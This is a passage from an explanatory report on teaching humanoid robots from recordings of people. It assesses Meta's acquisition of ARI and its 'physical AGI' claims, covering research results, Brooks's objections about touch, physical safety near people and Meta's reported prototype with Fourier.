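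HuGE's developers also had to fill in the missing joint readings. They replayed each person's movements on a simulated G1 and recorded its joint readings. In simulated tests, adding these readings raised the average success rate by 5.0 and 2.9 percentage points for two versions of the model and lowered it by 2.4 points for a third. They attribute the drop to the third version receiving the readings as text, which was sometimes cut off.

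Another option is to build a robot that resembles a person more closely. In *Human-as-Humanoid*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a humanoid upper body with 60 degrees of freedom, including 20 in each hand. Its reach is 2% longer than the median man's, and its hands are the same length. Because the differences in proportion were so small, software could convert video of people into joint commands at about 20 frames a second, faster than the cameras' recording rate of 15.

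After training on the converted recordings, the physical robot poured water, packed a bag, twisted a cap and placed a ring without any robot demonstrations of those tasks. This is the strongest sign so far that humanoids can learn new tasks from people alone. But the claim is narrower than EgoZero's, because the training may have included robot data from other tasks. The method also needs at least one external camera filming the person, in addition to the one on their head, which a contractor recording alone at home with a headset would not have.

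The human data was 4.8 to 7.2 times as fast to collect as teleoperation data. Times reported by Qiu and colleagues, an unrelated group, give similar ratios of 4.8 and 7.6.

### Does more human video keep helping?

*Ego Guidance* (2026) describes a way to learn from the cheapest recordings, which are videos with no hand tracking. The model learns to interpret images better by predicting a summary of what the camera will see next, but it learns how to move only from robot data. The researchers trained versions of the model with 0, 150, 450 and 1,500 hours of human video. Success on familiar simulated tasks barely changed, but success on altered versions of those tasks rose with each increase.

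The quality of the video mattered as well as the quantity. Training on unfiltered clips from Ego4D, a public collection of almost 4,000 hours of everyday video, made the robot policy worse than using no human video. Keeping only the 975 hours with a steady camera and visible hands made it better. With the amount of video held fixed, more variety in scenes, objects or actions did not consistently help. Yang and colleagues had found that more varied recordings improved EgoVLA, but their more varied mixtures also contained more data, so the two results are compatible.

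On a physical two-armed robot, the Ego Guidance model succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts, compared with 22 for $\pi_{0.5}$, which had learned from a larger collection of robot data. The Ego Guidance model had also learned from about 8,000 hours of robot data, so human video supplemented the robot data here rather than replacing it. Both models rarely managed to load a toaster, hang up a cup or uncap a bottle.

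More egocentric pretraining also helped two of HuGE's three versions, but hurt the one with the cut-off text. With the full pretraining, those two versions averaged 66.7% and 65.0% on seven simulated tasks, up from 58.3% and 60.2% with none. Human video accounts for only part of these gains, because the pretraining also included over 400 hours of data from real humanoids, as well as simulated robot data.

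Even the larger projects collect robot demonstrations for each task. In *LD4WAM*, Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on 5,086 hours of video, about three quarters of it showing people, then recorded 50 robot demonstrations of each of seven tasks. The model succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 63.3% for $\pi_{0.5}$, but the two models differ in so many ways that the gap can't be attributed to human video.

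Generalist's GEN-1 learned from about a hundred times as much data. It is the best evidence that additional human recordings continue to improve robots' performance well beyond the amounts universities have tried, although Generalist ran the tests itself. ARI would have had thousands of hours of recordings at most, much closer to what the university projects used than to what Generalist used.

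## What did ARI mean by "physical AGI", and does the argument for it hold?

The fullest public explanation of ARI's goal is the post in which Wang announced the sale on 1 May 2026. Waters quotes several sentences of it, which make four claims:

1. Serving the market that ARI saw requires training "a truly general-purpose physical agent".
2. That agent will be humanoid.
3. Progress at scale will come from learning directly from human experience, and not from teleoperation alone.
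4. Meta has the key components needed to build it.

Wang said ARI had learned from its customers that it needed a general-purpose agent. He presented the use of a humanoid body and human data as beliefs. Neither follows from the need for generality, since a general-purpose agent could run on wheels, and HumanEgo trained a simple gripper on recordings of people. But the beliefs support each other, because researchers have to convert the recordings less when a robot's shape is closer to a person's. If one belief is wrong, the case for the other is weaker.

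### A goal without a test

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Physical AGI would presumably match them at most manual work. But ARI never said how many jobs a robot had to do, how reliably, or in what surroundings, so no one could tell how close the company was to achieving it.

A test would need to specify who chooses the tasks, how much training and help the robot gets, and how often it must succeed. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed something similar in September 2025 in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which challenged developers to have robots do chores instead of sports. The 15 tasks ranged from opening doors to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt, and he thought the hardest might take developers a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they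 beat it*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the tasks within months.

In Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), robots succeeded 52% of the time on average, after the company had trained its general model further on each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data. This is fast learning, but a company could work through any published list of tasks this way, one at a time. A test of generality should therefore keep the tasks secret until the day of the test and allow only one or two demonstrations of each.

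It also needs many attempts. If a robot fails with probability $p$ each time, its chance of getting through $n$ independent attempts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 attempts without a single failure.

A reasonable test might consist of 50 unannounced household jobs in each of ten unfamiliar homes, with no remote operator and at most twice the time a person would take. Figure AI's own test of whole tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes probably comes closest.

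### Does the work call for one general-purpose agent?

The argument for a general-purpose robot is strongest in homes. Loading a dishwasher takes perhaps ten minutes and folding laundry twenty, so a separate robot for each chore would stand idle nearly all day and take up space. Figure's chief executive makes a similar case, contrasting one humanoid with "millions of different types of robots serving unique tasks".

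General training also helps with individual jobs. When Physical Intelligence trained a model for the same chores without the usual training on other robot tasks, the robot never succeeded. It made 9% progress on average, compared with 72% for the full model.

In a factory or warehouse, however, one job can last all day, and a machine designed for it may be cheaper and more reliable. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter robot that Pinto used, gives examples. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, points out that a single German supplier sells over 1,000 varieties of two-jawed gripper, and that shippers have adopted soft packaging partly because suction cups can grab it easily. In other words, businesses often change the job to suit the machine. (Brooks has a stake in this, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse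 robots and has to compete with humanoids for investors' money.)

Each step towards generality also seems to take about ten times as much data, Holson told Scientific American. If nine hours of recordings teach a robot one task at one table, two such steps would take 900 hours. A specialised robot can do without much of that data because its owner controls the lighting, the table and the objects.

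Wang's own evidence was ARI's experience with its unnamed customers. Those customers may have wanted one robot for many jobs or several robots that each did one job well. In either case, a company with 20 employees would have had good reason to develop a general model, because starting again for every customer takes too much work. The case is therefore stronger for a general-purpose model than for a general-purpose robot.

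### Does the agent have to be humanoid?

People design buildings and tools for human bodies, so a humanoid can in principle use them unchanged. Brooks accepts part of this argument. He notes that people also use their elbows, torsos and feet when they handle things, and that many machines have foot pedals.

Two of Physical Intelligence's failures support the case for human-like hands, because more training would not have solved them. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, and it could not peel an orange without a metal tool.

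But the company's successes are evidence against needing a human body for most chores. Its robots had pincer grippers and no legs, and some could not move from place to place. Holson had included tasks such as using a key and turning a sock inside out because he expected them to need hands with many fingers. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain in challenge* quotes him as later writing, "I was wrong on all those counts."

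Physical Intelligence wants its models to control both existing robots and future devices, and Generalist develops models for more than one kind of robot. This approach lets a company put off choosing a robot body. It can gain experience with cheap arms now and move the model to a humanoid later, as Hu and colleagues did with Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$. Generalist's recordings of people wearing sensors show that a company can also invest heavily in human data without committing to humanoids.

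Some customers want a body that is better than human. The chief executive of FedEx, which was still running pilot programs, said that robots for loading trucks might need "a couple of elbows" and more degrees of freedom because packages vary so much.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a humanoid. Holson prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head. Brooks predicts that within 15 years people will call robots with wheels and one to three arms "humanoid". Wang did not say whether his agent needed legs or five fingers. If he meant an upright robot with two arms and capable hands, his belief is plausible. Legs are harder to justify, because they help mainly with stairs, pedals and uneven ground, and they make the robot more dangerous.

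### Can a robot learn dexterity by watching?

Brooks mainly objects to the training data. His 2025 essay is about companies such as Figure and Tesla, which planned to teach humanoids from video of people, but his objection also applies to Wang's claim about human experience.

Supporters of this approach expect robots to learn to use their hands from large amounts of video, much as speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from large amounts of data. Brooks replies that none of those systems learned from raw data. Engineers first cut speech into short frames and separated its frequencies, arranged pixels in a grid, and broke text into tokens. They knew which information to keep because people had long used telephones, cameras and writing to preserve speech, pictures and language for someone elsewhere. People have not learned to record, send and replay touch in this way.

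He then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a demonstration at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles. A video of her first attempt would show her finger movements but not the sensations that guided them.

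Brooks also doubts that developers are teaching robots the right thing. They train a policy to turn current sensor readings into the next action, but he suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

Readers challenged him in the comments under the essay:

- One pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity was very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that without touch nobody can find an object by feel inside a bag.
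- Another argued that other sensors could make up for touch. Brooks said he had no objection to that, because he was criticising the use of ordinary cameras alone.
- A third recalled that sceptics had once thought language models could never master language without experience of the things that words refer to. The same reader admitted that there is no internet-sized collection of data on dexterity.

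Physical Intelligence's experiments are a better reply, because they show that robots don't need a sense of touch for at least some manipulation tasks. The company's robots used a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors, which Holson, who worked with Brooks, had thought such tasks would require. He explained that a wrist camera can see the rubber on the fingers and the object deform, which lets the model infer the force.

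This does not show that it can learn the same skills by watching people. Operators had demonstrated the tasks by controlling the robots remotely, so the recordings included the commands sent to the robot and a close view of its fingers, which an ordinary video of someone making a sandwich would lack.

Lin and colleagues' humanoid is more relevant because it twisted a cap and packed a bag without robot demonstrations of those tasks. This suggests Brooks was too pessimistic about some finger movements. But a few tasks fall far short of the general dexterity that he said video could not teach.

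Figure has since added touch. Its Helix 02 model, presented early in 2026, uses touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms. The company showed the robot walking and handling objects by itself for four minutes.

Learning from human experience can include touch data as well as video. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's movements and records what it touches, while the wearer feels resistance from its joints. Pinto's group recorded force with its own glove. Wang's claim could therefore hold despite the objection if ARI also collected touch data. The company's contractors wore headsets, but there is no public evidence that they wore touch sensors.

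### What would make a humanoid safe near people?

The part of Wang's post that Waters quotes does not mention safety. But Meta told Bloomberg that ARI's technology would help robots predict and adapt to what people do in "complex and dynamic environments". A robot would need to do both to work safely in a home.

Such a robot has to notice a person even when its own arm blocks the camera, estimate where they are going, and slow down or stop in time. Suppose someone walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second while its hand moves towards them at 0.5. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to bring its hand steadily to a stop, the gap between them shrinks by

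$$1.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.77 \text{ metres}$$

The robot would have to react while the person was still more than three-quarters of a metre away, which is often impossible in a narrow kitchen. Predicting movement helps because the robot can distinguish someone walking past from someone reaching for the same cup. But some predictions will be wrong, so the robot also needs a limit on how hard it can push or squeeze.

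A two-legged robot is hard to stop safely. Cutting the power makes many machines safer, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. Keeping the robot upright can also be dangerous, because the motors swing the legs quickly and a leg that misses the ground may hit someone. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot.

He also warns against judging large humanoids by small ones. A robot twice as big in every direction is about $2^3 = 8$ times as heavy. It also falls from twice the height, so it falls with roughly $2^4 = 16$ times the energy.

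A commenter who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, replied that companies can keep humanoids in separate work areas while the industry updates its safety standards. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate of the time until an industrial humanoid could safely leave its work area. Brooks was unconvinced. Separate work areas are reasonable in factories, but a household robot has to share space with people to be useful.

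The earlier formula for a run of attempts without a failure can also estimate how much testing a safety claim needs. To show with 95% confidence that serious injuries happen less than once in 10,000 hours, a developer would need about 30,000 hours of work near people without a serious injury. Ten robots running eight hours a day would take just over a year to reach that total.

ARI published no evidence that its models could predict or adapt to human behaviour. The EgoVLA model from Wang's laboratory predicted hand movements, but only those of the person wearing the camera. A household robot has to predict the movements of other people from an outside view. EgoVLA's average wrist error was also 8 centimetres, which is large when two hands are reaching for the same cup. To support Meta's description, a developer would have to report how well the model predicted the movements of people who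 were not in its training data, how often the robot gave way in time, and how hard it hit people when they collided.

### What could Meta add, and what has it done since?

In the quoted statement, Wang doesn't name the "key components" that Meta would bring together. Money and computing are obvious candidates, since Meta expected to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on capital investments in 2026. Meta also makes headsets and smart glasses that could record people at work.

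Meta had started its own robotics programme well before it bought ARI. GZERO Media reported in February 2025 that Meta was setting up a division under Marc Whitten, former head of the self-driving car company Cruise. The division would begin with household chores and eventually supply AI, sensors and software for other companies' robots.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, explained the plan to the journalist Alex Heath that September. Heath's *Humanoid robots are Meta's next 'AR-size bet'* reported that Meta was building a humanoid but wanted to license its software to any manufacturer whose robot met Meta's specifications. After Meta bought ARI, The Decoder's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to accelerate humanoid robot push* described the same plan and compared it to Google's licensing of Android to phone makers.

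Like Physical Intelligence's approach, this plan needs models that work on robots designed by other companies. Meta could make the problem easier by specifying a standard humanoid body, though Bosworth did not think the hands had to be very human. He doubted that a hand needed 23 degrees of freedom and said two thumbs would be nice.

Bosworth also told Heath that the "sensor loop" a humanoid would need to take keys gently out of a pocket didn't exist, and that Meta would have to build the data set. Meta's AI laboratory was working with the robotics group on a world model for controlling a dexterous hand. Bosworth said he could see how Tesla collected enough data from its cars, but not how it would collect enough for robots. So seven months before the sale, Meta had the money for physical AGI but lacked the data on touch and hands. ARI may have helped with that, but Meta has not said so.

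On 31 October 2026, The Information, citing people familiar with the work, reported that Meta had built a prototype humanoid with Fourier. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to AsiaOne's *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026), and Fourier did not confirm it.

*Meta’s reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity* (Liu and Tao, 2026) reports that the robot, called Max, is about 1.5 metres tall and has five-fingered hands and a screen that imitates facial expressions. Meta and Fourier reportedly built it in about three months, and Meta's vice president of product for robotics spent almost two of them at Fourier's factory in Shanghai. Work on a second version began in September. It will have better hands, a new torso and extra sensors to help it handle stairs. Meta therefore still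 sees plenty to improve in the hardware, although Bosworth had said that hardware was not the bottleneck.

TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China’s Fourier* (2026) adds that Meta is using the prototypes for research and has set no launch date for a consumer robot. But Meta may be preparing to build robots in larger numbers. In October it advertised for a robotics engineer in Shenzhen to work on every stage from early design to mass production.

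Neither TechNode nor Liu and Tao mention ARI, Pinto or Wang in connection with Max. ARI's team could well be involved, since Meta assigned it to work with the company's robotics studio, and Wang's university group had used a Fourier robot in 2024. But this doesn't show that ARI's models control the prototype.

The founders' exact roles at Meta are also unclear. Index.vn reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, publicly welcomed them to Meta Superintelligence Labs at the time of the sale, but his message did not describe their jobs. Xiaolong Wang's papers on touch from May and June 2026 list him at UC San Diego, so they don't show what he is working on at Meta.
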